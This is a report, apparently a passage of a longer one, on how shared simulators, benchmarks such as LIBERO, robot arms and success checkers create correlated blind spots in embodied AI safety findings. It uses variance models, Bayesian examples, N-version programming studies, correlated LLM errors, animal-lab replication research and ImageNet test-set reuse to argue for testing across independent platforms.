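# Shared research platforms and correlated blind spots in embodied AI safety findings

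## What robotics labs share, and what it means for a result to generalize

Embodied AI is AI that acts through a body, real or simulated, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into actions, and in current research it is usually a trained neural network. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. To test whether a policy is safe or robust (able to keep working when the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction changes), researchers usually reuse a simulator, a set of benchmark tasks, a pretrained model and a type of robot that other labs already use. Together, these make up the platform of a result.

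Labs share platforms because trials on real robots take time and money, and because two teams can compare scores only when both ran the same test. But part of any measured result, called the platform effect, comes from the platform and would change on another one. Labs that use the same platform all have this effect in their results. A platform can also hide some failures, or be unable to produce them, which leaves every lab that uses it with the same blind spot. Both problems matter for safety findings, which are claims about whether, when or how often an embodied system causes or risks harm.

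### One experiment, layer by layer

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for studying whether a robot can keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. One of its suites, LIBERO-Spatial, contains ten versions of a task in which a simulated arm has to put a bowl on a plate. Each scene has two identical bowls in different places, so the policy has to work out from the instruction which one to move.

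The physics engine is the lowest layer of the simulator and computes motion, contact and friction. LIBERO uses MuJoCo, according to *AVA-VLA* (2025), one of the many papers that report LIBERO scores. Whether the gripper holds the rim of the bowl or slips off depends on how MuJoCo approximates contact. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO on robosuite, a simulation framework, meaning software that wraps a physics engine and adds robot models, controllers and sensors. Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues distinguish engines, frameworks and benchmarks in *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, and point out that researchers use "simulator" loosely for all three.

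Rendering is a separate layer that draws the images the policy sees. In LIBERO, these come from a camera facing the scene and another on the robot's wrist. The tests in *PAIR* (2026) use images of 256 by 256 pixels. A policy can come to depend on how these images look without anyone intending it.

The task suite fixes the instruction, the objects and where everything starts. Liu and colleagues print the scene file for a related task, in which the arm puts a bowl in a drawer. The bowl starts somewhere in a square 0.05 units wide, always at the same rotation, and the plate beside it starts in its own square of the same size. The tests in *PAIR* use LIBERO's official initial states, so policies from different labs can be tested on exactly the same arrangements.

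For each task, Liu and colleagues also supply 50 demonstrations, which human experts recorded by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. The policy learns by behavioral cloning, meaning it is trained to copy the recorded actions. If two labs train on this set, their policies learn to copy the same actions, including any habits of the people who recorded them.

Policies are usually built on a pretrained model as well. In 2023 Liu and colleagues used one only to encode the instructions, and trained the rest of the policy on robot data. Many labs now take a vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets and fine-tune it on the LIBERO demonstrations. Policies built from the same model start with the same abilities and gaps.

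The robot is a Franka Emika Panda, which *SmolVLA* (2025) describes as a single arm with seven degrees of freedom and torque control. Its reach, its gripper and how its controller turns commands into motion all affect which grasps succeed.

Finally, a success checker determines whether the attempt succeeded. In LIBERO, the checker is a goal predicate, which takes the state of the simulated world and returns 1 or 0. The goal for the bowl task is roughly On(bowl, plate), and the run ends as soon as the predicate is true. *OASIS* (2026) describes the usual setup of 50 attempts at each of the 10 tasks in a suite, or 500 attempts in total. A score of 95% means the checker returned 1 in 475 of them.

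This last layer may matter most for safety, because a check on where the bowl ends up doesn't measure how it got there. The arm could sweep another object across the table on the way and still be counted as successful. Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues (2024) generated training runs automatically for *RoboCasa*, a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks, and kept only the successful ones. They report that many of these still contained jerky motions and collisions. A success rate leaves this information out, although the researchers note that a program could detect much of it from the simulator's records.

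The computer that runs the simulation is also part of the platform. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran one policy on ten LIBERO tasks on two machines with the same type of graphics card but different processors. The simulated world diverged between the machines in all ten tasks, and in five the difference reached the camera images and the robot's actions. In one case they traced, a tiny numerical difference appeared at step 0, grew through the contact between bowl and table, changed the image at step 54 and the action at step 58, and altered the recorded outcome at step 88. Runs on the same machine matched exactly. Such differences add noise to individual attempts but don't necessarily change the average much.

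### How far labs really share these layers

The evidence for the common claim that most robotics labs work on the same platforms is uneven, and it is strongest for the task suite. Jiang and colleagues counted 551 papers that reported LIBERO results by 21 May 2026, with 79 of them (about one in seven) in March 2026 alone. They included only papers that printed at least one numerical LIBERO score. Their search left out several large indexes, including Google Scholar, so both figures are lower bounds. LIBERO was still the most widely reported benchmark for VLAs by November 2026, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

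These are counts of papers, not labs, and one lab can post several papers in a month. Many papers also report more than one benchmark. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), for example, gives results on LIBERO, CALVIN and SimplerEnv. Jiang and colleagues found that these three, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 are the five most reported benchmarks in robot manipulation. Whether a second benchmark counts as a second platform depends on the software it is built on.

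LIBERO and RoboCasa use the same physics engine, MuJoCo, and the same arm, the Panda. Nasiriany and colleagues built RoboCasa on robosuite, which runs on MuJoCo, and reused its controllers and model formats. RoboCasa supports other robots, including humanoids, but its main experiments use a Panda on a wheeled base. The two benchmarks also share an author, Yuke Zhu of the University of Texas at Austin. A lab that reports results on both has changed the tasks, objects and scenery while keeping the engine, framework and arm. *RoboCasa365* (2026) extends RoboCasa to 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchens and builds on the same platform.

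The other three benchmarks differ more. CALVIN also uses a Panda but runs on a different engine, PyBullet. SimplerEnv reproduces two real set-ups, one with Google's robot and one with a small arm called the WidowX. RoboTwin 2.0 tests two-armed tasks on five robot types, and *EmbodiedStudio* (2026) lists the Panda as one of them. SimplerEnv and RoboTwin 2.0 both run on the SAPIEN framework, which uses NVIDIA's PhysX engine. So a lab that adds SimplerEnv to LIBERO changes both the engine and the arm, while one that adds CALVIN changes only the engine.

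Brown and colleagues describe the landscape of tools as "often fragmented" and compare nine physics engines, twelve frameworks and sixteen benchmarks. They argue that researchers waste effort rebuilding baselines because there are too many tools, and that the field needs more common frameworks. This is nearly the opposite of the worry about shared flaws. But their survey also maps which tools depend on which, and it shows many dependencies on the open-source physics engines, so many benchmarks can rest on a few engines. The count of nine also slightly overstates the variety of engines, since it lists MuJoCo separately from MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors.

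Concentration also varies with the kind of robot. Brown and colleagues write that most recent papers on legged locomotion rely on Isaac Lab, an NVIDIA framework. They base their usage trends on approximate keyword searches for 2018 to 2024. They also suggest that labs may pick a tool because it is fast or easy to set up rather than because it is accurate. Navigation research uses other simulators, such as Habitat and AI2-THOR, and driving research uses CARLA. LIBERO's popularity does not directly affect findings in any of these areas.

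Real arms are harder to count. *The Franka Emika Robot* (2024), a survey by the arm's developers, calls it a "well-adopted reference platform" for research. The developers have an obvious interest in that description, but the Panda's use in four of the five leading manipulation benchmarks lends it some support. In *Franka Emika AI Platform Main Specifications*, Franka Emika and NVIDIA had proposed the Panda as a standard platform for learning manipulation, at €15,500 before tax for the arm, hand and controller. These sources don't show what share of labs own a Panda.

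Cheaper arms add variety to the hardware that labs use. *LeRobot* (2026) presents an open software library for robot learning and lists several arms that anyone can assemble from public plans, such as the SO-100 and the Koch v1.1. Each robot's share of use is hard to compute reliably from the paper's usage statistics, because the largest entry among robots outside its main categories is "unknown", with 2,370 datasets and more than 700,000 downloads. The most downloaded datasets still come from academic groups. *LeRobot* cites DROID as one of these, and Nasiriany and colleagues used DROID's hardware set-up to test policies on a real Panda.

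Labs that use different arms may still rely on the same software. *Robot Control Stack* (2025) describes a toolkit shared by four quite different arms, from a Franka to the hobbyist SO101, with a ready-made scene for each in the MuJoCo simulator.

TechNode reports that manufacturers shipped about 19,100 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, up from roughly 5,100 a year earlier, and that Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of them. AgiBot shipped about 8,400 (44%) and Unitree about 5,900 (31%), so two companies supplied three quarters of the total. More than 70% of the shipments went to industrial and commercial uses, so the figures don't show which humanoids researchers test, but they do suggest which ones a safety finding would need to cover.

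Most labs share a platform in one busy area, the testing of VLAs on simulated manipulation tasks, where the dominant benchmark, LIBERO, uses the MuJoCo simulator and the Panda arm. The same is probably true of legged locomotion, though with a different framework. Elsewhere the overlap is partial and a reader has to check each layer separately, so it is too broad to say that most robotics labs share a platform.

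### Four kinds of claim

Whether a result generalizes also depends on the claim drawn from it. Suppose policy A scores 95% on the bowl suite. Such a test could lead to four different claims, and a change of platform could undermine each in a different way.

A level is a statement such as "A succeeds 95% of the time". With 500 attempts, chance gives this figure a margin of about two percentage points either way, if the attempts are independent. That margin covers only chance variation on the platform tested. Levels are fragile because every layer affects them. A slipperier bowl or a different camera could change the score by any amount, and the margin can't be used to predict that change.

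A ranking such as "A is safer than B" depends only on the sign of *s*(A, P) − *s*(B, P), where *s*(A, P) is the score of policy A on platform P. If a new platform lowers both scores by ten points, the original scores no longer hold but the ranking does, because the shared loss cancels out. A platform that affects the two policies unequally can reverse the ranking. For example, moving the camera can do this if A has learned to rely on one fixed camera position and B has not. Comparisons between methods work the same way. Nasiriany and colleagues found that more simulated training data raised success both in their simulator and on a real Panda, so the direction of the effect generalized in that case.

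One good example is enough to show that a failure exists. If A picks up the wrong bowl after a harmless change of wording, then "A never confuses the bowls" is false, however many clean runs there are. Whether the failure also occurs elsewhere depends on its cause. If a policy misreads instructions, it will probably do so in another simulator or on a real arm too. But if a bowl shoots out of the gripper because of how the physics engine handles contact, that may never happen in a real kitchen. Finding a failure is therefore much more useful when its mechanism is known.

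The absence of a failure is the hardest of the four to carry over, and safety arguments rely heavily on it. If dangerous events occurred at a true rate of 0.6%, a test of 500 attempts would still record none about one time in twenty, since 0.994 to the power of 500 is roughly 0.05. So a clean result cannot rule out a danger that occurs once in every 170 attempts or so, even on the platform tested. More attempts would lower the rate that the test could rule out, but they would not reveal a danger that the platform leaves out. If no person ever enters the scene, the arm cannot strike one, and if the scoring program checks only the bowl, the score will not record a collision. Ten labs using that platform could each run a million attempts and all miss the same dangers.

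### Reproduction and replication

How much a second team learns from repeating an experiment depends on what it changes. Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues (2019) distinguish three cases in *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Repeatability means that the same team runs the same set-up again. Reproducibility means that a different team runs the same set-up, including code, data and environment, and gets the same result within experimental error. Replicability means that a different team gets a similar result with a different set-up, for instance because it has no access to the original code or data. They add that researchers still debate this vocabulary, and that some swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". The word "replicated" in a paper may therefore refer to either.

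Because this report is about shared platforms, it defines replication slightly more strictly than Lynnerup and colleagues do. A reproduction is a repeat by a different team on the same platform, and a replication is a test of the same claim by a different team on a different platform. Under their definition, a team that rewrote a policy from scratch and tested it on LIBERO could count as replicating the original. Under ours, it would be a reproduction, since the engine, images, arm and checker all stayed the same.

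Reproductions are still useful because they can expose coding mistakes, lucky runs and missing details, any of which can make a level or a ranking wrong. They cannot detect a platform effect, because they hold the platform constant. A replication can detect one, but only in the layers it changes. Retesting a LIBERO claim in RoboCasa tests whether it depends on the tasks and scenery, but not whether it depends on MuJoCo or the Panda.

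## Why agreement among labs on one platform can be weak evidence

If ten labs test a policy on the same benchmark and get nearly the same score, most readers will trust that score more than a single lab's. How much more they should trust it depends on where the errors come from. Averaging the labs' scores tends to cancel errors that arise separately in each lab, such as a bug or a lucky run, but it doesn't remove an error that comes from the platform, because every lab has it.

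### A model of labs that share a platform

A simple statistical model treats a lab's result as a sum of three parts:

result = truth + platform effect + lab effect

The labs want to know the true value, such as how often a policy would drop a bowl in the kitchens where people will use it. All labs on a platform share the same platform effect, and each lab also has its own lab effect. The model assumes that the two effects are independent, average to zero over many platforms and labs, and have variances σ²_P and σ²_L. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, gives the typical size of the error.

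Averaging k independent quantities divides their variance by k. This applies to the lab effects. The platform effect is a single quantity that appears k times, so averaging leaves it unchanged:

variance of the average = σ²_P + σ²_L/k

Adding labs shrinks the second term towards zero, but the variance never falls below σ²_P. Suppose both effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. One lab's result is then typically off by about 7.1 points, the average of ten labs by 5.2 and the average of a thousand labs by 5.0. If ten labs each used a different platform, their average would typically be off by 2.2 points.

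The labs can't detect the platform's shared error by comparing their scores, which differ only because of the lab effects. If ten labs calculated the uncertainty of their average from that scatter, they would get 5/√10, or about 1.6 points, when the typical error is 5.2 points.

The same model shows how many independent labs the group is worth. Let σ² be the total variance of one lab's result, σ²_P + σ²_L, and let ρ be the platform's share of it, σ²_P/σ². This share is also the correlation between the errors of any two labs on the platform. Since σ²_P = ρσ² and σ²_L = (1 − ρ)σ², the variance of the average becomes

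σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

An average of n fully independent labs would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of labs:

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ten labs and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many labs join, the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the "design effect" that Leslie Kish described in 1965.

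Researchers who use panels of language models as judges already use a formula that converts the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online products. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 for pairs from the same model family and 0.34 for pairs from different families, so mixing families reduced the correlation but left much of it in place. The panel was still more reliable than any single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and found that they were worth about two independent votes.

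The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and the real value for robotics labs will depend on the claim. It can be lower for a ranking of two policies than for the level of either one, because any effect the platform has equally on both cancels out.

### Clean safety reports

In the case that matters most for safety, several labs look for a hazard and none finds it. Averages don't describe this case. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a possible blind spot weakens the labs' reports as evidence that the hazard is absent.

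Suppose there is a 50% chance that a robot arm has a particular hazard, such as striking a person who reaches across the table. There is a 20% chance that the platform can't show it, perhaps because no person enters the scene. If the platform can show it, each lab independently has a 50% chance of finding it. Assume that no lab reports a hazard that doesn't exist.

If the hazard exists, five labs can all miss it in two ways. Either the platform can't show it (probability 0.2), or the platform can show it and all five labs are unlucky (0.8 × 0.5⁵ = 0.025). The total is 0.225. If there is no hazard, five clean reports are certain. Since the odds were even at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the hazard exists after five clean reports:

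0.225/(0.225 + 1) ≈ 0.18

Five more clean reports from the same platform change very little. The chance that all ten labs miss a real hazard is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.201, so the probability of the hazard falls only to 17%. If the second group of five labs instead uses a platform whose blind spots are independent of the first one's, the chance that both groups miss a real hazard is 0.225 × 0.225, or about 0.051, and the probability of the hazard falls to 5%.

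| Clean reports | Chance of this result if the hazard exists | Probability of the hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 labs on one platform | 0.225 | 18% |
| 10 labs on one platform | 0.201 | 17% |
| 5 labs on each of 2 platforms | 0.051 | 5% |
| 2 labs on each of 5 platforms | 0.010 | 1% |
| 1 lab on each of 10 platforms | 0.006 | 0.6% |

The last four rows all involve ten labs. The gains depend on the platforms being independent, but LIBERO and RoboCasa are not, because they share an engine and an arm. Suppose that when one platform can't show the hazard, there is a 50% chance that the other can't either. Five clean reports from each would then leave the probability of the hazard at about 10% instead of 5%.

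The result also depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance of a blind spot. If that chance were 5%, clean reports from a single platform could lower the probability of the hazard to about 5%. If it were 50%, no number of clean reports could bring the probability of the hazard below 33%. To estimate the chance of a blind spot, labs have to examine what the simulator models and what the success checker records, or test somewhere else.

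### Programs written separately that fail together

The model includes only one source of correlation, the shared platform. People who work separately on the same problem can also make the same mistakes. Software engineers have studied this because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method gives very high reliability if the versions fail independently.

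Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that takes simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program.

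Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

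Many competent people might make some of these mistakes. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. But all 27 students used that specification, and Shape of Code reports no known published study that tests how much a shared specification contributes to such mistakes.

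Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's main proponents, and some of his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that a NASA-led group had since analyzed 20 programs from four universities and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The teams that wrote those programs had used a method close to one the critics used. The reply adds that different faults can cause failures on the same input. Some of the faults behind joint failures were in unrelated parts of the programs. Similarly, two robot policies with quite different weaknesses could both fail in the same cluttered scene.

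*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 generated programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more of these failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages.

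Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share. Averaging many labs has a similar limit, because σ²_P remains.

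Knight and Leveson's experiment covered only one application, and they wrote that N-version programming might still work, though less well than the theory of independent failures predicts. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Anyone multiplying small probabilities from several robot labs would face the same difficulty.

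### Language models and algorithmic monoculture

Language models are a closer comparison for current robot policies, since many policies are built on them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

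Shared origins explain part of the agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. But accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A lab that picks the best available model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

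Correlated errors can also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A lab that uses a model to decide whether a robot's behavior was safe could have the same problem.

Both leaderboards take their questions from one test, MMLU, and a flaw in a shared test can also produce agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a version with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, and in some such cases the test itself was at fault. In robotics, a faulty success checker would similarly give every lab the same wrong score.

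Economists and computer scientists study a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single crop planted over a large area can fail all at once. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), model employers who can only estimate how good an applicant is. Under monoculture, all employers make the same error about a given applicant, while otherwise their errors are independent. When errors are independent, employers collectively come to hire almost only the best applicants as the number of employers grows, provided very large errors are rare enough. When the error is shared, adding employers doesn't improve hiring at all.

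Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. With independent random rankings, the figure would be 0.3%.

A robot benchmark is a measuring instrument, so the relevant result about monoculture is that shared errors don't average out. Monoculture can have benefits in hiring, where Peng and Garg find that it gives more applicants their first choice of employer. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it is less of a problem than critics have supposed, but the objections they weigh are about decisions that affect people, such as the worry that one algorithm could shut someone out of every job.

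### How much agreement to expect

All the comparisons with chance above depend on how chance is defined. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that any claim that models agree too much requires choosing a baseline, and that the choice can reverse the conclusion. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study of correlated errors.

Suppose two robot policies each succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and a benchmark has equal numbers of both. Each policy fails half the time overall, so a baseline that uses only these averages predicts that both will fail together on 25% of tasks. But even if the policies have nothing in common, they will fail together on 41%, because both usually fail on the hard tasks. The extra 16 points come entirely from differences in task difficulty.

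Jo and colleagues tested this on data from the same two leaderboards. They used a method from educational testing to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then measured the agreement that these estimates did not explain. The correlations were much smaller than under Kim and colleagues' baseline, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

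The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found no clear excess agreement, although those models probably have much in common. The correlation appeared once they added models from other companies. If all the models in a sample miss the same questions, the method counts those questions as hard. The same would happen in robotics if every policy in a comparison failed at a task on one simulator. Researchers could not tell from the scores alone whether the task was hard or the simulator was wrong, and would need to test on a second platform to find out.

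This criticism weakens claims about why systems fail together, and it means a correlation measured on one set of models and questions can't be assumed to hold for others. But it doesn't justify treating the failures as independent. Knight and Leveson noted in 1986 that when programs fail on the same input, the reason doesn't matter to someone operating the system.

### The standardization fallacy and the case for common set-ups

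Animal researchers have argued about shared conditions for more than two decades. Laboratories usually standardize the strain of mouse, the cages and the test procedure to make small effects easier to detect. Critics warn of a "standardization fallacy". *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an apparent gain in reproducibility at the expense of external validity, meaning how well a result holds under other conditions. Stricter conditions narrow the range of situations that a result covers.

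The strongest evidence for the critics comes from Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*. They started with 50 published studies on whether cooling reduces brain damage after a stroke in rodents. The combined estimate was a 47.8% reduction, which they treated as the true effect. They then simulated experiments with 24 animals each, drawing the animals' results from either one of the original studies or several.

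A 95% confidence interval should contain the truth 95% of the time. When all the animals came from one lab, it did so only 48% of the time. Spreading the same number of animals over two labs raised the figure to 73%, and using four labs raised it to 87%. Adding animals in a single lab lowered the figure, because the interval narrowed without moving closer to the truth. Voelkl and colleagues found the same benefit from adding labs for twelve other treatments.

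Each of these labs had its own animals, equipment and procedures, so adding a lab changed much more than who did the work. This is closer to adding a new robotics platform than to adding another lab on the same one. The evidence also has limits. The "truth" was an average of the same studies that supplied the data, and in experiments with only 12 animals in total, spreading them over three labs raised the share of missed effects from 30% to 36%.

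The best evidence for common set-ups comes from Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings*. Seven labs measured how far mice moved after receiving a drug that makes them more active. Each lab first followed its own protocol, then all seven followed a shared one. The shared protocol cut the variance between labs by a factor of about 3.4 and made the size of the drug's effect much more consistent across them.

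In the model, a shared protocol reduces σ²_L. Closer agreement doesn't show that σ²_P is small, because labs with a common bias would also agree closely. In this case, all seven labs had also found the effect of the main dose under their own protocols, so the direction of the result did not depend on the shared protocol.

Common set-ups also make comparisons more precise. In the earlier example, both effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. If two labs test two policies on different platforms, the difference between the scores has a typical error of 10 points. If they use the same platform and it affects both policies equally, the error falls to about 7 points. Sharing a platform therefore makes the ranking more reliable, but it doesn't make either score more accurate.

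As a compromise, each lab could deliberately vary its own conditions, but experiments with mice have given this approach little support. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues varied the lighting and the time of testing and found no further reduction in the differences between labs. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (2011) reports a six-lab study in which deliberate variation tended to help but was too weak to account for the differences between labs. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* (2023) reports another six-lab study, in which the breeding site had little effect on most measurements, so varying it could not help much. Variation helps only if it covers the conditions that affect the results. A robotics lab that changes textures and lighting in one simulator may leave the important errors in place if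 they come from how the simulator handles contact.

Current guidance on animal studies combines the two approaches. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (2026) recommends detailed central protocols but says labs should not harmonize every aspect of a study.

### How many labs to put on each platform

The variance model can also show how to divide a budget between more labs and more platforms. Let c_P be the cost of adding a platform and c_L the cost of adding a lab. With m platforms and n labs on each, the total cost C and the variance V of the overall average are

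C = m(c_P + n·c_L)

V = σ²_P/m + σ²_L/(mn)

Solving the first equation for m and substituting it into the second gives

V = (c_P + n·c_L)(σ²_P + σ²_L/n)/C

When this is multiplied out, only two terms in the numerator depend on n. One is n·c_L·σ²_P, which grows with n, and the other is c_P·σ²_L/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, and this gives the best number of labs per platform:

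n* = √((c_P/c_L)(σ²_L/σ²_P))

The total budget doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger budget should pay for more platforms with the same number of labs on each. If a platform costs nine times as much as a lab and the two variances are equal, the best number is three labs per platform. A budget of 60 times the cost of a lab then pays for five platforms with three labs each, or for one platform with 51 labs. The average across the 15 labs on five platforms has about a quarter of the variance of the average across the 51 labs on one.

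According to the formula, another lab on a platform adds less when shared protocols bring the labs there into closer agreement. If standardization cuts σ²_L by a factor of 3.4, as it did for the seven mouse labs, and σ²_P stays the same, the best number of labs per platform in this example falls from three to between one and two.

These numbers are also illustrative, and the cost of a new platform varies widely. Adding a second simulator, as some driving researchers have done, may take only software work, while adding a second type of robot also requires buying hardware. The formula minimizes the variance of an average, so it applies to levels and rankings. For reports that find no safety problem, the earlier table is a better guide, and most of the improvement in that table comes from adding the second platform.

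An individual lab has little reason to act on either calculation, because it would have to pay for the new platform and lose the easy comparison with published scores, while most of the benefit would go to everyone else who relies on the finding.

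## What reliance on ImageNet did to findings in image recognition

For more than a decade, image recognition researchers shared a platform called ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs first released in 2009. They used it to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to a class such as "tabby cat". Researchers have since replaced the test images, the training images and the labels, and their results show which kinds of finding still held.

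Most papers used the subset of ImageNet from a 2012 competition. It has 1,000 classes, many of them narrow, with roughly 1,000 training images each. ImageNet's creators collected candidate photographs through web searches and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. A classifier's top-1 accuracy is how often its first guess matches the label, and its top-5 accuracy is how often the label is among its first five guesses. Because the competition's test labels were never public, researchers usually compared their models on the same 50,000 validation images.

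Testing repeatedly on the same 50,000 images carried two risks. Researchers keep the changes that raise a score, so part of the progress could have come from changes that happened to suit those images. The images could also share a feature that every model came to depend on, and testing on them could not reveal that dependence.

### A new test set made the old way

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked for the first problem by building a new test set with the original procedure. The researchers took photographs from Flickr, the original source, that were uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, also used for the original, looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. The researchers mixed in some of the old validation images to measure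 how often workers selected them, then sampled ten new images per class with matching selection rates.

Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's drop in top-5 accuracy equaled about five years of progress, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Model | Original top-1 accuracy | New top-1 accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
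| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance explains only about one point of the drop. The rest does not look like the result of years of tuning on the old test set, which should have hurt the newest models most. Each point gained on the old set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder.

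The selection rule alone had a large effect on accuracy. When the researchers took the ten images per class that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set, compared with 12 points lower for the harder set. Both new sets came from the same pool of images, and the researchers had checked their labels. But selection rates can't fully explain the drop, because workers selected the images in the harder set slightly more often on average (73% of the time) than the original images (71%).

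### Why the test set lasted

Reusing the test set did surprisingly little damage. In theory, if researchers choose each new model after seeing earlier scores, the error in a score can grow to the order of √(k/n) for k models and n test images, or about 14 percentage points for 1,000 models and 50,000 images. If they choose models without looking at the test set, the error is only of the order of √((log k)/n), or about 1 point.

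Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, suggest that ImageNet models were too similar to overfit much. Across pairs of 66 models, both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. A model overfits when it scores well through luck with particular images. Similar models have similar luck, so testing many of them gives few chances for an unusually lucky score. By the standard calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models chosen in advance and still expect every score to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

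The similarity that protected the test set also means the 66 models shared many errors. All of them misclassified the same 4.7% of images, or about 2,350. Some of these images were probably difficult, and others may have had the wrong label. But 66 independent models with typical accuracies would almost never all fail on the same image.

### Rankings on a deliberately different dataset

Recht and colleagues changed only the test images, but Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, changed the training data too. They built a dataset of the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes that ImageNet doesn't contain. A program selected the images from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web images, by comparing each caption with the class definition. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. The two datasets look different enough that a classifier could tell which one an image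 came from 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They knew how the designs ranked on ImageNet, so they fixed the same tuning budget for each in advance to avoid steering the results towards that ranking. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly proportional on the two datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

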